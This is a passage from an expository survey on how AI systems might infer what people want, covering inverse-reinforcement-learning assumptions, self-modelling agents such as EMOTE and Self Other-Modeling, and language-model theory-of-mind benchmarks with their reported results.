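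Infante and colleagues then ask what would be left if all the mistakes disappeared. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts need not determine which he prefers. If they don't, he can choose whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without making any error of reasoning. If a critic insisted that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and it would not be evidence of what Joe had wanted all along.

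Some mistakes do have a clear goal behind them. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay too much for electricity because the tariffs are confusing would rather pay less for the same supply. Similarly, the man with the coffee wanted sugar and would say so as soon as he tasted the salt. So their criticism applies less to the intent of a single action than to what a person values overall. An observer can know that Joe intends to take the cake even if there is no fact about whether he prefers cake to fruit.

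*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification using "structural" rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of "procedural" rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This account does not need a second agent inside the person. But requiring attitudes to fit together would show only that something is wrong with the two prices for the mug, not which one to change. Infante and colleagues had criticised the work of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and in their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

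They suggest that economists could instead "regularise" choices, which means adjusting inconsistent data to fit a simple model without claiming to have found the person's true preferences. An AI assistant could do the same. To make a decision, it might assume that a mug is worth about $5 to someone, without treating that figure as the person's true valuation.

### Inner conflict

In other cases, a person has too many goals rather than too few. Sotala uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Both desires are real, and neither is a factual mistake. A model that represents the addict with a single reward function has to either treat one desire as the goal and the other as an error, or combine the two with weights.

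Other apparent conflicts do have a clear answer. In a test called "Less Is More", a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, even though they understand the rule. They can't stop themselves from pointing at what they want, so their goal is easy to infer. But an observer who looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

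For people like the addict, Sotala tentatively prioritises what a person likes over what they merely want, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. Many people would agree, but the rule fits poorly with cases like someone who forces themselves to train for a marathon. They may dislike every session, yet few would call the training a compulsion.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go along, and that some values can't be compared on a common scale. They therefore propose that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards for a good assistant that the people concerned would agree on, instead of trying to satisfy one person's preferences. A good assistant still has to know that the man wanted sugar, but it can tell him what is in the jar without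 first deciding what he ultimately cares about.

### Inferring values from other values

An observer who has learned some of a person's values can use them to infer others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met. Although he has not seen how the cousin behaves towards scorpions, he is confident that the cousin does not want one in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as staying healthy.

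In his account, the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each xᵢ is another outcome that o affects, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value of xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam values catching the flu at −50 and staying well at 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 0.02 with a vaccination and 0.10 without one. The impact of the vaccination is then (−50 × 0.02) − (−50 × 0.10) = 4. If she dislikes injections enough to give r a value of −1, being vaccinated is worth 3 to her overall, and an observer who knows these numbers can predict that she will get the vaccine.

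The inference also works in the other direction. An observer who sees Miriam getting vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict that she will stay away from a friend who has it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer only that she finds vaccinations rewarding, because its reward function does not include her reason for valuing them.

Knowing people's reasons helps most in new situations, where there is no past behaviour to learn from. Sotala describes how American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, at any height. Once aeroplanes were invented, this would have allowed landowners to stop any flight over their property. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests this seemed acceptable because landowners lost little they cared about, while everyone gained new ways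 to travel. A record of what landowners had wanted before aeroplanes existed would not have been enough to predict this outcome.

De Font-Reaulx's method partly addresses Armstrong's worry about unusual situations, since people who have never seen a kind of catastrophe still have reasons to want to avoid it. But the method needs some correct values to start from. If an AI had adopted the reversed reading of Miriam, in which she wants the flu and acts against her own wishes, it would use the same formula to infer that she values not being vaccinated.

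The formula also uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the risks.

### Ways to give a machine the assumption

Developers could try to write the assumption down, as in Armstrong's 2019 research agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about the agenda, people would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining preferences, and the AI would do most of the work of inferring what each person wants. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that the system starts from "partial preferences", which are simple judgements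 that A is better than B within the mental model the person was using at the time. The system sorts these by level, ranking wishes about one's own wishes above ordinary wishes, and combines them from the top down. It would therefore take account of the addict's wish not to want the drug before it took account of the craving.

The advantage of written rules is that people can read and argue about them. But it is hard to write down an ability that people use without knowing how it works. Chess masters found it difficult to turn their skill into a program, and reading other people is much less orderly than chess.

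Learning from human judgements avoids this difficulty, because people only have to say what someone wanted, without explaining how they know. Byrnes proposes this approach, and the clickbait detector is a small example. The system's answers then depend on whose judgements it learns from. If all the labels come from one culture, it may treat that culture's way of explaining behaviour as the only one. People can check its answers in familiar cases, but they may not have reliable judgements of their own in unfamiliar ones.

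Another possibility is to build a machine whose mind resembles a human one, so that it can use its own mind as a guide to others, as simulation theory says people do. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers this kind of approach for "brain-like" AI. Such a machine might cope better with new situations, because it could work out what it would want in the person's place. However, its developers would have to know which parts of the human mind matter for this and copy them closely enough. If they left one out, the machine would misread people by assuming that their minds work like its own.

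## Programs that model other agents on themselves

Researchers have built small programs that use themselves as a model for understanding other agents. Most of the agents they observe are other programs in simple games, and the researchers made them similar to the observer. The designs differ in what they take from the observer. One applies the observer's values, others reuse its policy or its estimates of what actions are worth, and the most recent ones start from its model of the world. Each design assumes that the other agent shares whatever it takes from the observer, and this assumption determines which mistakes the design can recognise.

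### Using the observer's values

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, wanted a robot to do its task without harming others nearby, even if its designers had forgotten to penalise the harm. A cleaning robot, for instance, should not vacuum the cat. They started from a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the robot can expect from action a in state s. They then trained a second network, which chooses the robot's actions, towards this target:

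y_emp = βy + (1 − β) γ max Q(s_emp, a′)

Here, y is the ordinary target, which counts only the robot's own reward. The state s_emp is the next state with the two agents' places swapped, so the last term is the reward the robot could expect from then on if it were in the cat's place. The number β sets how selfish the robot is, from 0, where it considers only the cat, to 1, where it considers only itself.

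Suppose driving on is worth 50 to the robot but harms the cat, while waiting is worth 40. By its own standards, the robot values being in the cat's position at 0 if the cat is harmed and 40 if it isn't. With β = 0.5, driving on scores 25 and waiting scores 40, so the robot waits. It would drive on if β were above 0.8.

In the experiment, the robot earned one point for each time step it survived, up to 500. When the robot and cat collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. If the robot was harmed, the game ended; if the cat was harmed, it left the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, because harming the cat removed the only danger. They did eventually learn to survive without harming it. A penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also reduced the harm, but a designer has to think of that penalty in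 advance.

This design assumes that the other agent wants what the robot wants, rather than inferring its intent from behaviour. Nothing in the formula depends on what the cat does, and in the experiment the cat moved at random. If the robot liked sweet coffee and knew that the jar held salt, it would correctly judge that the man had spoiled his coffee, but it would judge the same of someone who enjoys salt in coffee. Bussmann and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for rewards that many agents share, such as avoiding physical harm. They suggest that it could provide a starting assumption about an unfamiliar kind of agent, which inverse reinforcement learning could later correct.

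### Using the observer's policy

An observer can instead assume that the other agent acts as the observer would if it had that agent's goal. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, a method in which a player infers the other player's goal by working out what its own goal would have been if it had acted the same way.

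The player has a neural network that takes in the state of the game, its own goal and its guess at the other player's goal, and returns a probability for each action. To interpret the other player, it runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess at the other's goal, in ten small steps per move, to make the action it observed the other player take more probable. The network's weights change only at the end of each game, when the player learns from its own reward.

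As in simulation theory, the method takes P(action | goal) from the observer's own habits. It starts with all goals equally likely and passes on only its best guess, so in the tea example it could not use the knowledge that the person usually wants tea.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three games. In one, two players had 20 moves between them to collect coins in three colours. Each player had a secret colour, and both received the same reward:

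R = (coins of the first player's colour)² + (coins of the second player's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

Collecting three coins of each player's colour and two of the third colour would earn 9 + 9 − 4 = 14 points. Players who inferred their partner's colour early could help collect coins of both players' colours and avoid the third. Raileanu and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed three alternatives in this game, including one that trained a separate network to predict the partner's moves.

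A player that models others on itself automatically allows for them making the same errors it does. In the maze with one key, a short-sighted observer would itself unlock the near door with probability 0.6 if it wanted the far prize and 0.9 if it wanted the near one. After seeing the player unlock that door, it would use these figures to put the probability that the player wants the far prize at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40. An observer that planned the whole route would put it at about 0.05. Training the observer to play better could therefore make it worse at understanding weaker players.

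The design does not include false beliefs. Both players see the whole board, and the observer interprets the other player's move using the true state of the game. Only the other player's goal and next move are hidden from the observer.

### How EMOTE works

Empathic deep Q-learning assumes that the other agent wants what the observer wants, while Self Other-Modeling only considers goals that the observer has been trained to pursue. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both weaknesses in *EMOTE*. In their example, someone who loves chocolate but dislikes liquorice sees another person enjoying liquorice. The observer can understand how much the other person is enjoying it by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

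The observer in EMOTE is a "learning agent" that is still being trained on its own task. It watches an "independent agent" whose policy is fixed and whose rewards it doesn't know. The two can take the same actions, and the learner has access to what the other agent sees. The method then works as follows:

1. Record the other agent's state sᵢ, its action aᵢ and the state that followed.
2. Feed sᵢ into a neural network, the Imagination Network, which returns an altered state sₑ. In the example, sₑ would show chocolate where sᵢ shows liquorice.
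3. Feed sₑ into a copy of the learner's own value function, Q_learn, to find out what each action would be worth to the learner there.
4. Turn these values into probabilities by the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, and compare them with the action the other agent took.
5. Adjust the Imagination Network, but not the copied value function, to reduce the loss.

The loss has two parts:

L = (1 − δ) × [−ln π(aᵢ | sₑ)] + δ × ‖sᵢ − sₑ‖₁

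The first part penalises an imagined state in which the learner would probably not have done what the other agent did. The penalty is about 0.1 if the learner would have taken the observed action with probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The second part adds up the differences between the real state and the imagined one, so that walls and floors stay as they are and only the necessary features change. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts, and high values worked best in practice. As δ approaches 1, the imagined state becomes a copy of the real one, and the learner attributes its own rewards to the other agent, much as in empathic deep Q-learning.

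An earlier version of *EMOTE* (2023) illustrates this with pellets. Agent 1 wants green pellets and sees Agent 2 move left towards a red one. In Agent 2's place, Agent 1 would have moved down, towards a green pellet. If the Imagination Network swaps the two colours, Agent 1 would also move left, so it can treat Agent 2 as wanting red pellets the way Agent 1 wants green ones.

The learner now takes the worth of the action in the imagined state as its worth to the other agent in the real one, and calls the result Q̂. The Bellman equation, which in its usual form builds the worth of an action from rewards, can then run backwards to give the reward:

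R̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

This subtracts the discounted worth of everything that comes later, leaving the reward for the action itself. Suppose stepping onto a red pellet has an inferred worth of 10, nothing valuable comes after it, and γ is 0.9. The reward for that step is 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10. The step before it has a worth of 9, so its reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The method therefore infers that Agent 2 wants the pellet but is indifferent to walking towards it.

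### Why EMOTE gives a single answer

The same behaviour can fit many reward functions. As Senadeera and colleagues point out, an agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. EMOTE nevertheless returns a single reward function, because the backwards equation gives exactly one R̂ for each Q̂. A wrong Q̂ would also give exactly one R̂, so getting a single reward function does not show that it is correct.

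EMOTE infers what another agent values from its behaviour, but estimates how much it values those things from the learner's own values. This relies on the assumption that the learner and the other agent are "analogous", meaning that for everything one of them values, the other values something to a similar degree. Suppose one agent values each pellet at 10, another values each at 1, and neither cares about anything else. They behave identically, so a learner that values its own pellets at 10 will attribute a value of about 10 to both.

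Assuming that another agent wants things about as strongly as the program does puts both agents' rewards on the same scale, which is convenient if the program has to add them together. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves the scale open, and researchers often set it afterwards with a rough correction. If the other agent is a person, however, the assumption would fix the strength of their wants in advance. It also does not rule out the reversed reading, in which the other agent hates red pellets.

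The answer is also unique only for a given trained Imagination Network. Several imagined states can make the same action best, and the second part of the loss only favours those closest to the real state.

### What the experiments found

In one game, a learner collected its pellets alongside two pre-trained agents that wanted pellets of other colours. The learner earned nothing for stepping on their pellets but could do so, for example to take a short cut. Senadeera and colleagues trained it to be considerate by using a weighted sum of its own reward and the rewards it had inferred for the others. The table compares a selfish learner, three older inverse reinforcement learning methods and two versions of EMOTE, one that alters each feature of a scene separately and one that alters the whole image. The benchmark replaces the Imagination Network with a hand-written rule that swaps the right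 colours.

| Method | Games won | First agent's pellets taken | Second agent's pellets taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 95% | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| EMOTE, by feature | 93% | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| EMOTE, whole image | 93% | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| Cascaded supervised IRL | 87% | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Structured classification IRL | 96% | 2.29 | 1.72 |
| Relative entropy IRL | 94% | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Hand-written benchmark | 91% | 1.75 | 1.08 |

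The whole-image version took as few pellets as the benchmark, while the feature-based version did no better than relative entropy IRL. Few of these differences are reliable, because each pellet count has a margin of error of about 0.3. EMOTE had a clearer advantage in the rewards it inferred. It gave both agents a positive reward for their own pellets, which two of the older methods did not do consistently. The third older method inferred that the agents strongly disliked taking steps.

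Four further games tested whether the learner would help another agent or refrain from harming it. In the assistive games, either the other agent or one of its pellets was shut behind a door that only the learner could open, by stepping on a button. In the adversarial games, the other agent could harm the learner, and pressing a button temporarily reversed their roles. The learner earned points for harming the other agent, so a considerate learner had to give up those points. "Earlier method" in the table is the researchers' previous system, which infers rewards without EMOTE.

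| Game and measure | Selfish | Earlier method | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole image | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1, door opened | 44% | 99% | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| Assistive 2, door opened | 9% | 17% | 40% | 38% | 19% |
| Adversarial 1, other agent harmed | 50% | 45% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Adversarial 1, games won | 46% | 26% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
| Adversarial 2, other agent harmed | 29% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 3% |
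| Adversarial 2, games won | 73% | 31% | 44% | 47% | 33% |

EMOTE clearly beat the earlier method in the second assistive game and the first adversarial one. However, it still left the door shut most of the time in the second assistive game, although the paper's summary gives door-opening rates as above 83% on average.

The imagined states show how the learner interprets the other agent. In them, the learner's own pellets usually turned into floor, and the other agent's pellets took on the colour the learner likes. The adversarial games had a setting that determined which agent could harm the other. When the other agent had that power, the imagined state mostly gave it to the learner, although the network had not been given the meaning of the setting.

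### Can EMOTE recognise a mistake?

By definition, the imagined state is one in which the observed action is the learner's best action. If the other agent does something foolish, the Imagination Network searches for a state in which that action would have been sensible. The network therefore has no direct way to represent an action as a mistake.

Suppose a learner that is rewarded for sweet coffee observes the man stirring in salt. The network could make his action the best one by changing the salt to sugar in the imagined state, which would match the man's belief that the jar contains sugar. But EMOTE's analogy assumption treats the change as a difference in tastes rather than beliefs, so EMOTE wrongly infers that salt is to him what sugar is to the learner, even though the imagined state fits either interpretation.

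Rare mistakes mislead the learner less, because the training averages over many observations and the Boltzmann rule allows for some random error. If the man took sugar on nine mornings out of ten and salt on the tenth, always in the same situation, the best fit would give the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Taking salt would then score about 2.2 units (ln 9) worse than taking sugar, so the learner would treat it as a poor choice. This works only if the situation recurs and the man usually gets it right. If he always mistook the salt for sugar, he would still seem to like salt.

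The published experiments include no agents with false beliefs or deliberate errors. The closest case is in the second assistive game, where a pellet lay behind a door that the other agent could not open. The agent kept moving towards the door, and the Imagination Network sometimes turned the button in front of it into one of the learner's own pellets. Senadeera and colleagues consider this expected, because the agent moved towards the door much as the learner moves towards a pellet. But it misrepresents the agent's intent, since the agent could not press the button and wanted the pellet behind the door. In these cases EMOTE placed the goal where the attempt stopped, whereas Meltzoff's toddlers, who had seen only failed attempts, produced the act that the adult was trying to complete.

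Senadeera and colleagues name two other limits. If the other agent's goals are more varied than the learner's, the learner can represent them only crudely. If the two agents' goals have nothing in common, as when one collects things and the other explores, there may be no useful translation.

### Inferring how much a partner cares

EMOTE takes the strength of the other agent's wishes from the learner. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (February 2026, revised August), Albarracin, Pae and colleagues instead infer how much weight another agent gives to its partner's welfare. Active inference is a theory of behaviour in which an agent chooses actions that minimise "expected free energy", which is low when an action is likely to lead to preferred outcomes and to reduce uncertainty.

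Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent evaluates each action by

G = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

where G_self and G_other are the expected payoffs of the agent and its partner with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The number λ says how much the agent cares about its partner.

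The agent models its partner with the same possible states and outcomes as it uses for itself, but treats the partner's character as unknown. It keeps many hypotheses about four quantities: a general tendency to cooperate (α), how strongly the partner returns cooperation (ρ), how consistently it acts (β), and how much it cares (λⱼ). After each round, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the partner's move. Each hypothesis predicts cooperation with probability

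σ(β[α + ρf + 5λⱼ − p − 1])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, f is 1 or −1 depending on whether the agent cooperated in the round before, and p is how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate.

For example, if β and p are 1 and α and ρ are 0, a partner with λⱼ = 0.6 cooperates with probability 0.73, and one with λⱼ = 0 with probability 0.12. If the observer initially considers the two equally likely, a single act of cooperation raises the probability that the partner cares to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. But a partner with λⱼ = 0 and a cooperative tendency of α = 3 would also cooperate with probability 0.73. Because α and 5λⱼ are added together, the observer can only use its prior to distinguish a partner who cares from one who cooperates out of habit, however many rounds they play. When Albarracin and colleagues paired their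 agent with a caring partner, its estimate of α became strongly positive, although the partner had no such habit.

The simulations clearly separate understanding from concern. Pairs of agents with λ = 0 never cooperated, whether or not they could learn about their partner. In pairs with λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds. The payoffs largely determine this result. When the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5λ, so cooperation is better if λ is above 0.4. When the partner defects, the threshold is 0.2. An agent with λ = 0.6 therefore does better by its own standards if it cooperates, whatever its partner does. When paired with a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated, earning 0 points a round while the partner earned 5.

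The design allows for random errors through β, but not for false beliefs, since both players know the payoffs and see every move. It also does not infer how far ahead the partner plans. An agent with λ = 0.3 that considered only the current round cooperated 47% of the time with a partner that copied its last move. When it planned two rounds ahead, it cooperated 95% of the time, because it could foresee that its partner would defect in return. An observer that does not model planning depth could easily mistake the short-sighted agent for a less caring one.

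The agents also have less in common with their models of their partners than empathy suggests. Albarracin and colleagues explain that the agent uses separate modules to predict its partner's moves, rather than running its full decision process from the partner's position.

### Finding the agent first

All these programs are told from the start which part of the scene is an agent. A machine watching a street would have to work this out, and movement alone wouldn't be enough, since a falling apple also moves. In *Artificial Empathy* (August 2026), Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan try to identify agents and model them at the same time. Their system treats something as an agent if it can predict that thing's behaviour with a modified version of itself.

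They first train an ordinary agent on one game. It learns to encode what it sees, to predict what each action will lead to, and to estimate how good each resulting state is. A copy of this agent becomes the starting point for the observer, which watches another agent play a different game. The observer sees only the changing scene, without being told which actions the other agent took. It assigns a probability P(a) to each possible action according to how valuable the result would be, and uses these to predict the next state:

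p*(s′ | s) = Σ P(a) q′(s′ | s, a)

Here, q′ is the observer's prediction of what action a would lead to. The observer then adjusts all its parts to bring the prediction closer to what happened. Penalties keep it close to the original agent and discourage it from spreading its probabilities evenly over all actions.

In the test, the original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food on a 15-by-15 grid. The observer watched an expert that headed for the lower-left edge and a decoy that wandered at random. The observer then had to play the expert's game itself. After 35 episodes, it scored far better than a random walk and came close to the expert over five runs. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that it had implicitly learned to tell the expert from the decoy, because it could not have learned the expert's game from random movements.

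The test measures imitation, so it does not show whether the observer can recognise a goal that the expert fails to reach. The criterion for agency could exclude some people, because someone who made unfamiliar mistakes might be as hard to predict as the decoy. Kuhn and colleagues describe their results as early and have not yet tested the system with several agents, a partly hidden scene, or an original agent very different from the one it observes.

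### Mirror symbols

*Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) describes another way to connect the observer's experience with someone else's behaviour. The proposed agent would learn symbols from the states of its own sensors and motors, and would use the same symbol for performing an action and for seeing someone else perform it. Bennett and Maruyama call these "mirror symbols", after mirror neurons. If the agent had a symbol for being burned, seeing someone touch a hot pan would call up its own experience of being burned. It would also have simple drives resembling hunger and pain, to make its experiences more like human ones.

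The paper is a specification and reports no working system or experiment. Bennett and Maruyama distinguish an agent that imitates a list of correct responses from one that has inferred the rule behind them. An observer needs this distinction to discard mistakes. But the rule they want the agent to learn has to account for every exception in its examples. If the agent learned people's intentions the same way, its rule would also have to account for the salted coffee, unless someone had already marked it as a mistake.

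### Which designs allow for mistakes

The table compares the designs that researchers have tested. None of them was built to separate mistakes from goals, so the last two columns follow from how each design works, not from experiments with mistaken agents.

| Design | Taken from the observer | Inferred about the other agent | False beliefs | Planning limits and slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic deep Q-learning | Values and knowledge | Nothing | No | No |
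| Self Other-Modeling | Policy | Goal | No | Only those the observer shares |
| EMOTE | Value function | What corresponds to the observer's own goals | No, interprets them as tastes | Rare slips in familiar situations |
| Active inference agents | Structure of the model | Habits, consistency and concern for the partner | No | Random errors, but not planning depth |
| Artificial empathy | A complete agent, as a starting point | Adjustments to that agent | Has a place for them, but training works against them | Random errors, and limits the original agent shares |

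The artificial empathy framework comes closest to representing a false belief. It has one part for how the other agent perceives the scene and another for what that agent expects each action to do. However, the observer trains both parts by predicting what happens next. If the woman with the thermostat expects a higher setting to warm the house faster, a model with the same expectation would predict the temperature badly, and training would correct it. Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by learning people's expectations from their choices in tasks with known goals.

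These designs could in principle include the explicit models of error from earlier sections. For example, EMOTE could treat its imagined state as the other agent's belief whenever that agent could not see what was really there. Nobody has tested this combination.

### Does a machine need to use itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that empathy is only one way to predict other minds. People depend on it because they can't model another brain from scratch or quickly rewire part of their own into a different kind of mind. A computer program can use part of its memory to run a separate model, with different algorithms if these fit the other mind better. On this view, a machine can model another mind as it would anything else in the world, and has no reason to put itself in anyone's place.

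This objection applies only partly to the programs described here. Yudkowsky warns against mixing data about another mind with one's own mental state, and most of these programs don't do that. EMOTE, for instance, consults a copy of its value function. But they still rely on the assumption that the other agent resembles them, which a separate model could do without. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes such a model, which learns how other agents behave from observations of many of them, with only weak assumptions about what drives them.

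One argument for assuming that other agents are like oneself is that it saves a great deal of work when it is true. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that an agent that can assume "you are like me" already has a model of the other agent. In the coin game, a player with Self Other-Modeling only had to find out which of three colours its partner wanted. The rival that trained a separate network had to learn how the partner played, and it scored lower. This is some evidence for the argument, but the rival also made no explicit guess at the partner's goal, which may explain part of the difference. Da Costa and colleagues accept that an agent has to learn a separate model when the other mind has a different structure, which they leave to future work.

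A machine that helps people is in that position, so modelling them on itself would save work but lead it to misread them systematically. A separate model of people avoids these errors, but the machine still needs the missing assumption about goals, which it cannot get from predicting behaviour accurately.

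## Language models as judges of what people are trying to do

A large language model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote, and in much of that text people explain their own or others' behaviour. Novelists describe what a character wanted, witnesses describe what they thought a driver was about to do, and people who write to advice columns describe a quarrel and what they meant by it. Anyone who tells the story of the salted coffee will write that the man took the salt "by mistake", a judgement that a record of his movements does not include.

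Language models are therefore an obvious candidate to supply the missing assumption about goals. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns behaviour alone, because text also contains many observers' judgements of what people are trying to do. Those observers all use what Armstrong calls the empathy module. A model that predicts the text well has to predict their judgements too, and it learns to do so without anyone writing the module down as rules.

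There are two reasons to be cautious about judgements learned from human writing. A model that learns from people's explanations will also learn their errors. And writers tend to describe behaviour in words that already contain the intention. For example, "she searched the drawer" implies that she wanted something from it, but a video of her hand in the drawer does not show whether she did.

Published tests cover three abilities: answering questions about a mind that a text describes, inferring a goal from actions alone, and acting helpfully on that inference. An assistant needs all three, but a model can have one without the others.

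### Questions about a described mind

The classic test is the false-belief task. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for the ball? The right answer is the basket, although the reader knows the ball is no longer there.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. He suggested that theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, may have emerged in these models without anyone designing it. Tomer Ullman had replied to an early draft in 2023 by changing small details of the stories. In one story, a person reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn and believes it. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate.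 A system would make this mistake if it matched the story to familiar ones instead of working out what she believed.

Those models are now more than three years old, and the classic tasks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best newer models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks had used, average accuracy clustered around 90% to 100%.

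Questions about what another person perceives were the main exception. The median score on them was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have hurt them particularly on spatial problems. The weakness still matters because inferring intent often depends on knowing what the person could see.

A model can also answer a question correctly while misunderstanding the person it is about. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list what every character in 895 short stories believed, and compared the lists with reference lists. They also asked ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at both, answering 80.67% of the questions correctly but scoring only 61.63 out of 100 for its lists. Gemma 3 27B came second for its lists and ninth for its answers.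 Some models answered every question about a story correctly but said a character knew about an event that happened when the character was absent.

In the tea example, that error alone could make an assistant bring coffee. The exact scores in *OmniToM* deserve less weight because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking changed little.

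### Inferring a goal from actions

Models do much worse when they are not told what the person is thinking. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, used 600 questions from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people moving around a home, opening cupboards and picking things up. Each question is about either what the person believes or what they are looking for, and has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

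The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method called PDDL-MIND, in which the language model translates the story into a formal list of actions. A conventional program then carries out the actions one at a time, rejecting any that are impossible. The language model answers from the resulting record of who was where and what they had seen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

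| Model | Beliefs, reasoning alone | Goals, reasoning alone | Beliefs, with the record | Goals, with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.6 | 42.0 | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 43.5 | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 51.5 | 92.7 | 89.0 |

On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was excellent at inferring beliefs but no better than chance at inferring goals. With the record, it inferred goals nearly as well as beliefs. Most of its difficulty with goals therefore seems to have come from losing track of the scene, and Yi and colleagues argue that such benchmarks mainly test the ability to keep track.

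Poor bookkeeping explained only some of the errors. Forty questions that GPT-4o got wrong even with the record were inspected, half of them from a second benchmark, and in 27 it had reasoned badly from a sound record. In one, Karen opens the microwave, sees a packet of chips and leaves it there, yet GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

Inverse planning shows why this is wrong. Suppose someone who wants chips takes them 90% of the time, and someone who wants something else leaves them 95% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, walking away lowers the probability that Karen wants chips from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.10. The evidence is that she did not take the chips, and stories seldom draw attention to what a character did not do.

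Newer models do not necessarily do better. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) put the MMToM-QA questions directly to GPT-5.4, which answered 48.67% correctly across beliefs and goals. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 64.17%. The two studies used different prompts, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but neither model was close to the 82.5% that people score.

### Acting on the inference

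An assistant also has to use what it infers about a person to help them. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) tests this with 590 scenes in simulated homes. In 390 of them, someone has a false belief. For example, Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table, David puts it in the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and walks around. A good helper works out that she is looking for the apple and fetches it. In the other 200, someone has an unstated goal. For example, a person who puts a carrot on a chopping board and then starts searching probably wants a knife.

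The models watched the scenes as video or still images and wrote a plan. The main score is the share of steps in a reference plan that also appear in the model's plan. GPT-4o scored 2.91%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.54% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.35%. The score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 0.22% to 15.40% after training on other scenes from the same set.

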